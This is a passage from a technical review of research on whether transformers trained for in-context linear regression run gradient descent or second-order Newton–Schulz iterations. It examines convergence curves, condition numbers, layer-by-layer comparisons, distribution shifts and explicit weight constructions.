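(1 − ηλ)²ᵏ

over the eigenvalues of S and over the prompts. The directions with large eigenvalues contribute most of the early improvement. Once their errors are gone, the slow directions make up most of what remains, so each further step removes a smaller share. Prompts with a small λmin prolong this slowdown in the average.

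This can happen even with identity covariance. In explaining the rates, the 2023 version of the paper refers to well-conditioned problems with κ ≈ 1. In this experiment that is true of Σ, but the network has to work with S, which comes from a small random sample and is not well conditioned. With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, the condition number of S is typically in the thousands. In the limit of large matrices with as many examples as dimensions, and a step size of 1/λmax, the average squared error is 8% after 100 GD steps, 4% after 400 and 2% after 1,600. Quadrupling the number of steps only halves the error, so convergence is sublinear in the strict sense.

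The same averaging slows Newton–Schulz. Since k iterations from αI equal 2ᵏ GD steps, each iteration multiplies the average squared error in this limit by about 0.71. Starting from αS, the factor is about 0.84. An exact second-order method would therefore appear to converge linearly on these prompts. Whether an averaged curve looks linear or superlinear depends on prompt lengths as well as on the algorithm. Comparing a transformer with algorithms on the same prompts avoids much of this problem, because the averaging affects all of them.

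### From an algorithm to a rate

Fu and colleagues narrowed their claim between 2023 and 2024. In the first version, they wrote that transformers "learn to implement higher-order optimization methods" and that the learned algorithm was very similar to Iterative Newton. They presented the proof that a transformer can carry out Iterative Newton under the heading "Mechanistic Evidence", although the proof gives no evidence about trained weights.

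By the 2024 conference version, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu and colleagues had changed "implement" to "approximate" in the abstract and referred to a rate instead of a method in the title. They now state that they do not claim the transformer runs Iterative Newton in particular. In their talk slides, they label the proof "Theoretical Justification" and summarize the main result as TF ≈ IN = log(GD), meaning that the transformer needs about as many layers as Iterative Newton needs iterations, and that this number is the logarithm of the number of gradient descent steps.

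The new wording fits the evidence better, but it is still stronger than the error curve alone supports. Fu and colleagues infer the use of second-order information by combining the curve with known lower bounds for gradient methods, which requires an assumption about how many gradient steps a single layer could perform.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments give reasons to doubt that trained transformers run any standard algorithm exactly. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes a 12-layer transformer trained on least-squares problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns. The test problems had the same range of eigenvalues as the training problems but a different distribution of targets, which serve as the labels. GD should still work on these problems, since its convergence rate depends on the eigenvalues, but the transformer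 generalised poorly. A convolution-based model, applied repeatedly, had 10,000 times less error than the transformer on the unfamiliar targets.

This result counts against exact Newton–Schulz as much as against exact GD. Both produce weights that are linear in the labels, so doubling every label in a prompt doubles the prediction and leaves the relative error unchanged. A network that loses accuracy when only the scale of the labels changes must be computing something else, at least outside its training range. It could still approximate either algorithm on data like its training data, where Fu and colleagues measured its convergence rate.

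*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* reports a similar failure. Accuracy is nearly perfect on data from the training distribution but drops abruptly once the data differ moderately from it, whereas least squares remains exact if the labels still follow a linear rule. One proposed cause is that attention concentrates on a small part of the prompt, so the prediction no longer uses all the examples. Newton–Schulz and full-batch GD both need every example at every step, so a network in that state could not carry out either.

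Comparisons of final error are also evidence against the idea that each layer performs one plain GD step. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) tests a small linear-attention model on regression with a slope and an intercept. The model's average squared test error was 0.000058, comparable to that of four steps of a simplified one-parameter GD with a well-chosen step size. The known construction for this prompt format needs three layers to perform two GD steps, but the trained model appears to have had only two layers. It may have learned a more efficient form of GD or a different method, and the final error does not show which. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, which found transformers that relied mainly on layer normalisation, calls the experimental evidence for learned GD "still unclear".

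Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a layer-by-layer replication, using systems of 15 equations. The layers did not follow a standard gradient method, which supports Fu and colleagues, but the update inferred from the weights was not Newton–Schulz either.

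## Tests on ill-conditioned regression problems

Ill-conditioned problems test the hypotheses more severely because on easy problems, all the candidate algorithms finish quickly and their error curves are hard to tell apart. When κ = 4, reducing the error in the slowest direction to 10⁻³ takes 14 steps for GD with the best fixed step size, 7 for the best first-order method and 5 for Newton–Schulz from αI. When κ = 10,000, the counts are 34,539, 381 and 17. A 12-layer network that performs one step per layer could complete the two faster methods on the first problem, but no gradient method would get far on the second.

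### The experiment with κ = 100

Fu and colleagues repeated their layer-by-layer comparison on inputs whose covariance matrix Σ has condition number 100. Ten of its 20 eigenvalues equal 100 and the other ten equal 1, so the inputs vary strongly in ten directions and weakly in the rest. Each prompt has a new random eigenbasis, so the strong directions change from prompt to prompt.

If Σ were the same in every prompt, training could store its inverse in the weights as a preconditioner. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analyse this case for linear attention. With a fixed Σ and unlimited examples, a single layer reaches zero error and further layers add nothing. But the stored inverse fails on a new covariance Σ′, because each layer then multiplies the error by

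I − Σ⁻¹Σ′

This factor is −99 in a direction whose variance rises from 1 to 100, so a deeper network does worse. Bordelon and colleagues find that depth helps even with unlimited examples if the eigenbasis instead changes from prompt to prompt during training.

A fixed preconditioner helps little when the eigenbasis varies randomly across prompts. If it amplifies some directions relative to others, it improves the conditioning on prompts where those directions are weak but worsens it on prompts where they are strong. In the worst case, it multiplies the condition number of Σ by its own. A network that does well on these data must either correct for each prompt's S during the forward pass or use a method that works despite the poor conditioning.

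Fu and colleagues report that the transformer did well on ill-conditioned problems. Its performance closely matched that of 21 Newton–Schulz iterations, about the same number as with identity covariance, while GD needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The table gives the best-matching steps for each layer, the iteration count at which an algorithm's prediction errors are most similar to the layer's.

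| Layer | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8–12 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Newton–Schulz, identity covariance | 5 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 16–21 |
| Newton–Schulz, κ(Σ) = 100 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 18 | 19–21 |
| GD, κ(Σ) = 100 | 100 | 200 | 600–800 | 1,500 or more | 2,500 or more |

The GD count for layer 7 is imprecise because the similarity score barely changes over a wide range of steps. It reaches 0.982 at 1,500 steps and levels off at 0.984 from 2,300 steps until the comparison ends at 3,000. Still, the GD counts grow roughly exponentially from layer to layer while the Newton–Schulz counts grow linearly, as expected from a second-order rate.

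The agreement between the two final counts of about 21 is weaker evidence than it looks. Fu and colleagues say the counts agree because second-order methods depend only logarithmically on κ. But Newton–Schulz needs about 2 log₂ κ iterations to reach the weak directions when it starts from αS, as theirs does, so making κ 50 times larger should add about 11 iterations. The measurement probably keeps the count near 21. On both kinds of data, the similarity between Newton–Schulz and the last layers falls after about 21 iterations, perhaps because of rounding errors, so the best match can't be much higher than 21 whatever the transformer does.

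From layer 4 to layer 7, the transformer advances by the equivalent of 9 Newton–Schulz iterations on data with identity covariance and 13 on data with κ(Σ) = 100. A network that ran a fixed number of iterations per layer on all data would not advance faster on the harder, ill-conditioned problems. But in each experiment, training and test prompts came from the same distribution, so training could have adapted the method to the data.

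### How well conditioned is the identity case?

Even when Σ is the identity, an algorithm has to work with the less well-conditioned Gram matrix S of a small sample. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about the eigenvalues of large random matrices, gives an estimate for n examples in d dimensions:

κ(S) ≈ ((√n + √d)/(√n − √d))²

With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the estimated condition number κ is about 34. The typical value in matrices this small is nearer 25, because the extreme eigenvalues tend to fall inside the estimated range. The estimate rises to about 100 for 30 examples and 320 for 25, and diverges at 20. With fewer than 20 examples, the condition number of the nonzero eigenvalues falls again, reaching about 34 at ten examples.

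The identity experiment therefore already contains some badly conditioned problems. Bordelon and colleagues find that, as a result, extra layers in linear-attention models trained on such data help most when the number of examples is close to the dimension and stop helping when examples are unlimited.

Sampling also spreads out the eigenvalues in the κ(Σ) = 100 experiment. By the same kind of estimate, the strong eigenvalues of S with 40 examples range from about 1,000 to 9,000 and the weak ones from about 5 to 75, so κ(S) ≈ 1,700. Multiplying κ(Σ) by the factor of 34 from sampling gives a cruder estimate of 3,400, which is an upper limit.

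The next table shows how much error can remain in the slowest direction after 12 steps, with one step per layer. The column for first-order methods uses the Chebyshev lower bound, which is the smallest error any such method could guarantee for eigenvalues anywhere in the range. The Newton–Schulz columns use α = 1/λmax when the iteration starts from αI and α = 1/λmax² when it starts from αS.

| Data | κ(S) | Best first-order method | Newton–Schulz from αI | Newton–Schulz from αS |
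|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Identity, 40 examples | 34 | 3% | under 0.01% | 3% |
| Identity, 30 examples | 100 | 18% | under 0.01% | 66% |
| Identity, 25 examples | 320 | 49% | under 0.01% | 96% |
| κ(Σ) = 100, 40 examples | 1,700 | 85% | 9% | over 99% |
| Same data, upper limit | 3,400 | 92% | 30% | over 99% |

With identity covariance and 40 examples, a first-order method could reduce the error in every direction to 3%, or 0.1% when squared. A small error on these prompts is therefore evidence against plain GD but doesn't rule out faster gradient methods. Prompts with about 20 examples are hard enough that solving them would rule out those methods too, but the transformer doesn't fully solve them. Fu and colleagues find that the weights implied by its last layer agree less well with least squares when the number of examples is close to 20. Agreement with Newton–Schulz doesn't drop in the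 same way, but Newton–Schulz has not converged on these prompts either.

The κ(Σ) = 100 data clearly rule out one step of fixed-step GD per layer, since 12 layers would give only 12 steps, far fewer than the 2,000 GD needs. They would also rule out every other method that uses one gradient per layer if the transformer's final weights were accurate in the weakest directions.

But the same table is evidence against the transformer performing one Newton–Schulz iteration per layer from αS, as in the construction of Fu and colleagues. At κ = 34, this method does no better than the best first-order method, and at higher κ it does worse. To match 18 iterations by layer 7, the transformer must either perform the equivalent of several iterations per layer or start from a better matrix. If one layer can perform the equivalent of four Newton–Schulz iterations, there is little reason to assume it can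 take only one gradient step. A 12-layer network that multiplies by S twice per layer performs 24 multiplications, and 20 are enough to solve any 20-dimensional problem exactly if the method adapts its steps to each prompt, as conjugate gradient does. The final error alone therefore can't rule out such first-order methods in any experiment with d = 20 and 12 layers.

### How much the similarity scores reveal about the weak directions

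The transformer's prediction errors reveal little about whether it solved for the weak directions, because those directions contribute only 1% of the label variance.

The error similarity in the layer table has the same weakness. It compares two methods' errors over a whole prompt, and on these data the largest errors come at the start, when there are too few examples to determine even the ten strong components of w. By a rough calculation, the first nine predictions account for about 90% of the squared error of least squares. A method that solved for the strong directions and ignored the weak ones would have an error similarity of about 0.96 with least squares. The transformer's last layers have an error similarity of 0.985 to 0.988 with 21 Newton–Schulz iterations. Most of this score therefore reflects agreement in the strong directions, where the problem is much better conditioned.

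Fu and colleagues also compare weight vectors, which is a better test because weak directions have as much influence as strong ones. For a fixed set of in-context examples, they collect a layer's predictions on many test inputs, fit the weight vector that best reproduces those predictions, and measure its cosine similarity with each algorithm's weights. Ignoring the weak directions would produce an average similarity of about 0.81 with least squares. The last layer has a similarity of 0.935 with 21 Newton–Schulz iterations, so it has probably learned a good deal about the weak directions.

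However, GD with 3,000 steps scores 0.933, so this comparison does not clearly favour Newton–Schulz over GD. A match with 21 Newton–Schulz iterations also does not imply an exact solution, because if κ = 1,700, those iterations still leave about 23% of the error in the slowest direction, even with α close to its upper limit.

### Two groups of eigenvalues and learned step sizes

Having only two distinct eigenvalues in Σ makes the problem easier for gradient methods than κ = 100 suggests. With unlimited examples, S would be proportional to Σ and would also have two distinct eigenvalues. Conjugate gradient would then finish in two steps. GD could do the same with a step size of 1/100 followed by a step size of 1, after dividing S by the number of examples:

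(1 − λ/100)(1 − λ) = 0 for λ = 100 and λ = 1

This schedule works for every eigenbasis because its step sizes depend only on the eigenvalues. Drawing a new eigenbasis for every prompt prevents the network from storing directions, but the network can still learn the two eigenvalues during training and store suitable step sizes in its layers.

With 40 examples, the two eigenvalues spread into two ranges and the shortcut becomes less effective. A fixed schedule of 12 steps would leave roughly 80% of the error in the worst direction, not much less than the 85% for a spectrum without a gap. A method that adapts to each prompt could reduce this to at most about 60% by using ten steps to cancel the error exactly along the ten strong eigenvectors and the other two to reduce it along the weak ones.

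First-order methods do better on average error than in the worst case. A fixed schedule that uses 11 steps for the strong range and one for the weak range can reduce the average squared error of the weak weights to about a quarter of its initial value. Its prediction error with 40 examples would then be a few tenths of a percent of the label variance. The transformer's error on long prompts would have to be well below that to rule out even one gradient step per layer on these data. The similarity scores cannot show whether it is, because they average over all prompt lengths.

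On these data, Fu and colleagues tested BFGS, which matched layers 4 to 11 at a steady number of steps per layer, and L-BFGS, which was slower than the transformer but faster than GD. As with identity covariance, a match with BFGS does not rule out first-order methods. They did not report a comparison with conjugate gradient, which would be the most relevant alternative.

On preconditioning, Fu and colleagues reply that computing the inverse of S for each prompt appears to be as hard as solving the regression. They add that GD with a preconditioner converges only linearly, even on well-conditioned problems, whereas the transformer and Newton–Schulz converge superlinearly. The second reply is correct for a fixed preconditioner and step size, but step sizes that vary from layer to layer can also bend the error curve downwards.

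It also leaves out preconditioners that improve during the forward pass. Lutz and colleagues prove that the update rule they extracted from linear attention lowers the condition number at each layer, and that the number of layers needed grows only logarithmically with the initial condition number. This rule combines preconditioning with a second-order rate.

### Changing the data after training

A network that has stored step sizes for particular eigenvalues should behave differently from one that runs Newton–Schulz when the eigenvalues change. The two-step schedule above solves for directions with eigenvalues 1 and 100 perfectly. In a direction with eigenvalue 10, it multiplies the error by

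(1 − 10/100)(1 − 10) = −8.1

and near eigenvalue 50 it multiplies the error by about −24.5. Newton–Schulz has no such trouble between the training eigenvalues, because its error factor, (1 − αλ)^(2ᵏ) or (1 − αλ²)^(2ᵏ), shrinks steadily as λ rises from the smallest eigenvalue towards 1/α or 1/√α. If it can handle 1 and 100, it can handle 10 as well. Training on eigenvalues 1 and 100 and testing on values in between would thus separate a learned schedule from Newton–Schulz more directly than another test on the training distribution.

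Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, prove that a general version of this problem occurs in linear attention restricted to gradient-type updates. For certain training distributions, some weights reach zero training loss, but their error on other covariances within the same range grows exponentially with depth. A distribution shift that shrinks like 9⁻ᴸ, where L is the number of layers, is enough to cause a constant error. They prove only that such weights exist, not that training always finds them.

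The proof does not apply to looped transformers, which use the same weights in every layer and so cannot store a different step size for each. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that looped models generalise to most other covariances in the training range, provided that training includes enough matrices with large eigenvalues in every direction. They also note that the Newton–Schulz construction of Fu and colleagues uses the same weights for each iteration. A trained network that implements this construction should therefore still work on new eigenvalues within its range, even if it is an ordinary transformer with separate weights in every layer, like those in the experiments above.

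Gatmiry and colleagues trained linear-attention models on 10-dimensional problems with 20 examples. Every covariance was a multiple s of the identity, with two, five or nine values of s spread between 1 and 8. They tested the models on values of s up to 0.5 away from those used in training. The looped models were more robust than the ordinary ones in all three cases, most clearly when training had used only two values. This fits the idea that ordinary models learn step sizes for particular eigenvalues. But the restricted attention in these models leaves the inputs unchanged from layer to layer and allows only gradient-type updates, so the experiment cannot show whether a full transformer would do the same.

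Some changes of distribution do not distinguish the algorithms. Multiplying the inputs by a factor c, for example, multiplies S by c². GD with η = 1/λmax then diverges once c exceeds √2 (about 1.41). Newton–Schulz from αS with α = 1/λmax² diverges sooner, above about 1.19, because its starting residual depends on S². A network using either algorithm could therefore fail on larger inputs unless it resets the constant for each prompt.

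Multiplying the labels by ten raised the mean squared error of the transformer in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* by a factor of 10⁸. The same change raises the error of GD or Newton–Schulz by a factor of only 100, because it doesn't affect either algorithm's relative error. Bad conditioning cannot explain the transformer's failure, since the Gram matrices had a condition number of only 25.

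### Other spectra

*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested linear-attention models on data whose k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k⁻ᵃ, rather than data with two separate groups of eigenvalues. Each prompt had a new random rotation. The models learned the strong directions almost perfectly within a few layers but needed many more for the weak ones. The error fell as a power of depth, with an exponent that depended on the spectrum.

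The architecture forces this first-order behavior because the input vectors stay fixed across the layers and only the labels change. The prediction of an L-layer model can therefore contain powers of the covariance only up to L. The models of Bordelon and colleagues have the same structure, so their sensitivity to the spectrum illustrates first-order computation in a trained network but doesn't show what a transformer that can also transform its inputs would learn.

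Peng and colleagues found that a single layer with softmax instead of linear attention solved the same task for all the spectra they tested, because attention concentrated on the example that matched the test input and copied its label. This computation involves neither gradient steps nor an inverse, so performance that does not depend on the spectrum is not sufficient evidence of a second-order method.

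Copying works in this setting because the prompt is effectively infinite and always contains a matching example. It cannot explain the results of Fu and colleagues. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions and identity covariance, the closest example typically points about 60 degrees away from the test input, so its label is a poor guide to the right answer. Short prompts with a smooth spectrum would rule out both copying and the shortcut for two groups of eigenvalues, so they would test the second-order hypothesis more fairly than either experiment alone.

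## Models trained separately at each depth

Researchers can also train a separate model at each depth, one with a single layer, another with two and so on. They then compare each model's final loss (its average prediction error) with an algorithm's loss after a given number of steps. This avoids the readouts that researchers add after training to get predictions from middle layers, because each model is trained to make the predictions being compared. But models of different depths may learn different procedures, in which case their losses do not show the progress of a single algorithm.

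### What loss against depth measures

Even if every model learned gradient descent, the best step sizes would depend on the number of layers. Suppose S has eigenvalues 1 and 0.25. With one step, a size of 1.6 gives the smallest worst-case error and leaves 60% of the error along each eigenvector. With two steps, sizes of 1 and 4 remove all the error. The first step removes it along the first eigenvector but leaves 75% along the second, which the second step removes. A two-layer model could therefore be less accurate after its first layer than a one-layer model and still end up more accurate.

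Readouts measure one network's progress at each layer. Training a separate model at each depth shows how accurate a model with that many layers can be. This can rule out an algorithm as too slow for a given depth, but it cannot show that a network iterates at all. Fu and colleagues combined the two designs by taking readouts at every layer of a 12-layer and a 24-layer model. They found similar curves, but this does not prove that the two models do the same work per layer.

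In the second design, the fair rival to Newton–Schulz is GD with step sizes tuned for each depth. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives its lowest possible average error. Let r = d/n, with at least as many examples n as dimensions d. In the limit of large matrices, L steps with the best fixed schedule leave a fraction

rᴸ / (1 + r + r² + … + rᴸ)

of the label variance. The case L = 1 is easy to check. After scaling, the eigenvalues of S have mean 1 and mean square 1 + r, so the average of (1 − ηλ)² is smallest at η = 1/(1 + r), where it equals r/(1 + r). With as many examples as dimensions, five steps still leave a sixth of the variance. With five times as many, four steps leave only 0.13%, and it becomes much harder to tell gradient methods from faster ones.

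### Linear attention against gradient descent

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues made this comparison with ten examples in ten dimensions. A single trained layer matched one tuned GD step, with a loss of about 0.2. By the formula above, one step leaves half of the label variance unexplained, so always predicting zero would give a loss of about 0.4.

A five-layer model with separate weights in each layer reached a loss close to zero. Five GD steps with the best schedule would leave a loss of about 0.07, so each layer probably does more than one gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the model with GD++, a variant of GD that also transforms the inputs. After they tuned two numbers per step, five steps of GD++ agreed almost perfectly with the model's predictions. A looped model that applied one layer twice also beat two plain GD steps and matched GD++. But ten passes through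 one layer did worse than five separate layers, which suggests that separate step sizes for each layer can matter more than depth.

When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and labels in separate tokens instead of pairing them in advance, a two-layer softmax model matched only one step of GD and took about ten times as long to train. During training, shortly before the model's loss fell to the GD level, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the next token. The layer was probably pairing inputs with labels, as the first layers of Fu's model may also do. Using a layer for pairing makes the loss start falling one layer later, however fast the algorithm converges.

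### Newton-type iterations of higher order

Giannou and colleagues compare trained models with a family of algorithms that generalises Newton–Schulz. An iteration of order n raises the residual I − MS to the nth power. Newton–Schulz squares it and so has order 2, while the third-order iteration is

M ← 3M − 3MSM + MSMSM

Higher-order methods need fewer iterations, but each one takes more matrix products. One iteration of order n equals log₂ n Newton–Schulz iterations, so the number of iterations grows with log κ for every order. Fu's estimate of about three Newton–Schulz iterations per middle layer corresponds to one iteration of order 8.

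Giannou and colleagues (2024; AISTATS 2025) trained linear-attention models with one to six layers on 50 examples in ten dimensions. They varied one coordinate of a fixed test input and plotted the models' predictions beside those of the algorithms. The models' predictions lay between those of the second- and third-order iterations, equivalent to 1 to 1.6 Newton–Schulz iterations per layer.

Giannou and colleagues explain this by comparing the highest power of the matrix that each method can reach. One layer of linear attention can reach the third power, and two layers the ninth. The second-order iteration reaches powers 3 and 7 after one and two steps, and the third-order iteration reaches 5 and 17. They conclude that the model cannot outperform the third-order iteration, but this does not follow, because a well-chosen polynomial of low degree can have a smaller error than a badly chosen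 one of high degree.

The table compares average squared errors, as fractions of the label variance, when there are five times as many examples as dimensions. The errors are calculated for large matrices and inputs with equal variance in every direction. Both Newton-type iterations start from αS, where α = 1/λmax².

| Steps | GD, best schedule for this depth | Second order (Newton–Schulz) | Third order |
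|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 17% | 42% | 32% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 26% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.64% | 14% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 5.5% | 0.06% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.16% | under 0.001% |

GD is ahead of both Newton-type iterations for the first three steps and lies between them from the fourth. One tuned gradient step per layer would therefore place a model between second and third order on such data. The condition number of S is only about 7 in this setting, which is too low to separate the hypotheses.

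A model that beats Newton–Schulz at equal depth cannot be running one standard iteration per layer from the same starting matrix. It could be running several iterations per layer, starting from a matrix adapted to the training data, or using another method. Another method is quite plausible at low depth, where a single tuned gradient step leaves less than half the error that one Newton–Schulz iteration does. Beating Newton–Schulz is therefore evidence of a second-order method only if the model also beats the best gradient schedule.

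The measured curve is also uninformative beyond four layers, where adding more brought no significant improvement, although the third-order iteration would continue to improve rapidly. Giannou and colleagues attribute this to limitations in training and say that the best way to train linear transformers beyond five or six layers is still unknown. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) reports that similar models on noisy regression typically converged in fewer than ten layers, and that some of the deeper ones needed a different learning rate to remain stable. A plateau in loss against depth may therefore come from the optimiser used in training rather than the algorithm the models learned.

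Giannou and colleagues also tested inputs far outside the training range and found that the models had not learned the underlying linear function. GD and all the Newton-type iterations make predictions that are linear in the test input, however large it is, so the models did not implement any of them exactly. The architecture probably explains this. If the test token attends to itself, each layer of linear attention is a cubic function of the test input, and stacked layers can be nearly linear over the training range but far from linear outside it.

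### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation allowed Giannou and colleagues to train linear-attention models with up to 12 layers, and it improved predictions within the training range. They plotted the losses of these models against iterations of orders 4 to 10, which correspond to 2 to 3.3 Newton–Schulz iterations per layer. For the models without layer normalisation, they used orders 2 to 5. On test inputs outside the training range, however, the five-layer model seemed to do better than those with 7, 10 or 12 layers.

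In shallow models, layer normalisation had the opposite effect. Von Oswald and colleagues found that normalised one- and two-layer models did worse than one and two steps of GD, and that adding attention heads did not help much. They suggest that normalisation discards information about the inputs and labels. For example, a single layer that receives the test token only after normalisation must give the same prediction for x and 2x, although the correct answer doubles. But the normalised models did better than GD on inputs much larger than those in training, where GD's step size was too large.

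Normalisation also lets a network divide, which neither GD nor Newton–Schulz does once its constants are fixed. A network could use division to set the starting constant α separately for each prompt, which would speed up Newton–Schulz without changing its order. It could also use division to compute the answer without iterating, as some tiny models trained on simple regression did. A steeper loss curve with normalisation is therefore weak evidence for a higher-order Newton method. Fu's models use the GPT-2 architecture, whose layer normalisation may partly explain why they seem to advance faster per layer than the linear-attention models without it.

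The type of attention also matters. Von Oswald and colleagues could not get a single softmax layer with one head to match one GD step. Adding a second head closed much of the gap, because the two heads learned to cancel most of the distortion from the softmax. The number of steps per layer therefore depends on the architecture as much as on the algorithm.

### Logistic regression

Unlike least squares, logistic regression, which predicts labels of +1 or −1, takes Newton's method for optimisation several steps, because the Hessian changes with the weights. Giannou and colleagues used the loss

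f(w) = (1/n) ∑ᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + (μ/2)‖w‖²

with μ = 0.1 and 26 examples in five dimensions. They trained transformers with 1 to 40 layers to output the weight vector that Newton's method finds, then compared the values of f.

The trained models had a lower loss than Newton's method in the first layers. But the plot spreads each Newton step over 13 layers, because the theoretical construction of Giannou and colleagues needs at least 11 layers per step. Forty layers therefore cover only about three Newton steps, rather than the 40 they would cover at one step per layer, and models with fewer than 13 layers are compared with an unfinished first step. The result shows that the trained models use their layers more efficiently than the construction does, but it doesn't show that they converge faster than Newton's method.

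Gradient descent could produce the same result. If the inputs have length at most 1, as the theory assumes, the eigenvalues of the Hessian lie between 0.1 and 0.35. Gradient descent with the best fixed step size then multiplies the error by at most 0.56 per step, so less than 0.05% of the error remains after 13 steps. With one gradient step per layer, it would nearly solve the problem before Newton's method completed a single step on this scale.

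The plotted losses also span a narrow range, from about 0.6 to 1.0, and a weight vector of zero already gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Small differences in f are therefore weak evidence of how close a model is to the solution. Giannou and colleagues separately plot the models' error in predicting Newton's solution, on a scale from about 0.1 to 0.01, but a network could approach that solution by any method.

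### Models that reuse one layer

Looping a layer forces the network to apply the same operation at every step, so a plot of its loss against the number of loops is closer to an algorithm's error curve. Von Oswald and colleagues looped a layer trained for a single step. Its predictions soon diverged, as did those of GD with its tuned step size. After they multiplied each update by 0.75, both methods improved steadily and identically for 50 steps.

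When a prompt has as many examples as dimensions, the best size for a single step is 2/λmax in the limit of large matrices, which is also the step size at which repeated GD stops converging. Prompts with a slightly larger λmax therefore diverge, and multiplying the step by 0.75 brings nearly all of them back into the stable range. So a layer can implement GD correctly and still fail to converge when repeated, because training optimised it for a different number of steps.

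Theory for models trained with several loops points to a first-order rate. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a result of Gatmiry and colleagues that the optimal looped model performs one step of preconditioned GD per loop, with a fixed preconditioner close to Σ⁻¹ when examples are plentiful. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that the original guarantee allowed a final loss of order d^(5/2) L 4ᴸ/√n, which grows with the number of loops L and is worse than what a single layer can achieve. The 2025 paper instead proves that a number of loops proportional to log d is enough for a very small loss, and that two loops already beat one layer.

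This logarithm reflects linear convergence, so it does not indicate a Newton-like method. With a preconditioner close to Σ⁻¹ and many examples, the effective condition number is close to 1, so each loop of GD shrinks the error by at least a constant factor. Reducing the error to a fixed power of 1/d therefore takes about log d loops. A second-order method would need only about log log d.

Even in looped models, the learned procedure can depend on the number of iterations used in training. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) analyses a linear transformer that estimates the hidden weights over several passes. With few passes, the model can reach zero loss on the training distribution using parameters suited to that distribution. Training with more passes moves the solutions towards generic GD, which works for any dataset, and improves accuracy on unfamiliar data. A plot of training-distribution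 loss against passes would not show this change, because the loss would stay at zero throughout.

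## What a given number of layers can compute

A fast convergence rate is evidence for a Newton-like method only if a transformer can run such a method in the layers it has. This isn't obvious, because Newton–Schulz multiplies d × d matrices, while a transformer stores one vector per token. Fu and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that, with suitable weights, a transformer with k + 8 layers can return the same prediction as k Newton–Schulz iterations starting from αS. The size of its hidden states grows only linearly with d.

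### The construction of Fu and colleagues

Let the matrix T be the current approximation to the inverse of S. The construction stores T only through its effect on the example inputs, by keeping both xⱼ and Txⱼ at the position of each input xⱼ.

Three layers set this up. The first copies each input, so that its position holds it twice. In the second, attention scores pairs of inputs by their dot products and uses the inputs as values, which adds

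α ∑ⱼ xⱼ(xⱼ · xₜ) = αSxₜ

to the upper copy at position t. The third layer subtracts the original xₜ and leaves αSxₜ, which is Txₜ for the starting matrix T = αS.

Each of the next k layers performs one iteration. The query is −½xₜ, while the keys and values are the transformed inputs Txⱼ. Attention therefore adds

−½ ∑ⱼ Txⱼ(Txⱼ · xₜ) = −½TSTxₜ

because T is symmetric and the products xⱼxⱼᵀ add up to S. The sum over tokens does the work of a matrix product. The upper half of the hidden state is now (T − ½TST)xₜ, and the feed-forward network doubles it to (2T − TST)xₜ, the next iterate. In one dimension, with S = 4 and T = 0.1, attention adds −0.02 to 0.1, and doubling the result gives 0.16, as the Newton–Schulz formula requires.

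These layers use ReLU in place of softmax. Since ReLU sets negative scores to zero, each layer needs two heads, one for positive scores and one for negative scores. Fu and colleagues give both heads the same value matrix, which would produce the absolute value of each score. Reversing the sign of the second head's value matrix fixes this mistake, so the theorem still holds.

The last five layers compute the prediction. They copy each Txⱼ to the position of its label, multiply it by yⱼ, and add up the results to get the weight vector TXᵀy. They then copy this vector to the position of the new input and take its dot product with that input.

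### What the construction assumes

Set-up and readout take eight layers, so a 12-layer model has room for only four iterations. With 40 examples and identity covariance, κ is about 34, and four iterations starting from αS remove only about 1% of the error in the slowest direction. The theorem therefore can't explain the trained model's accuracy, even if training had found exactly the theorem's weights.

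The trained model also uses causal softmax attention in every layer. In the construction, only the set-up and readout layers use it, because Fu and colleagues build those layers from operations that Akyürek and colleagues (2022) constructed. The layers that perform the iterations use full ReLU attention, in which every position attends to the whole prompt.

Causal attention is a serious obstacle. The trained model makes a prediction after every example, so position t needs an approximate inverse Tₜ for the Gram matrix of the first t examples. Updating Tₜ requires Tₜxⱼ for every earlier input, but position j holds Tⱼxⱼ, which depends only on the first j examples. Fu and colleagues sketch a solution for prompts much longer than d, where the average of xⱼxⱼᵀ hardly changes from one position to the next. They leave the error analysis to future work, and the prompts in their experiments contain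 at most 2d examples.

GD does not have this problem. Position t can carry its own weight vector, and the layer needs only the original examples from earlier positions to update it. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) prove in *AlgoFormer* that a causal transformer can approximate GD in this way, but they leave open whether it can also approximate Newton's method.

A network could avoid the mismatch by storing all of Tₜ at position t, but for d = 20 this symmetric matrix has 210 distinct entries. Fu and colleagues trained successful models with only 32 or 64 numbers per hidden state, so those models probably do not run a separate Newton–Schulz iteration for every prompt length.

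### Other constructions

The first construction of this kind, by Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), took thirteen layers per Newton–Schulz iteration because it used a general template for running programs on a transformer. Giannou and colleagues (2024) reduced this to two layers of linear attention for a general matrix and one for a symmetric matrix such as S. For regression, their network needs k + 3 layers to run k iterations, with 4d + 3 numbers per hidden state. It stores the current approximation of the inverse explicitly, spread over d tokens, and its input must contain identity matrices as well as the data. With twelve layers it can run nine iterations, after which about 64% of the error in the slowest direction remains when κ = 34.

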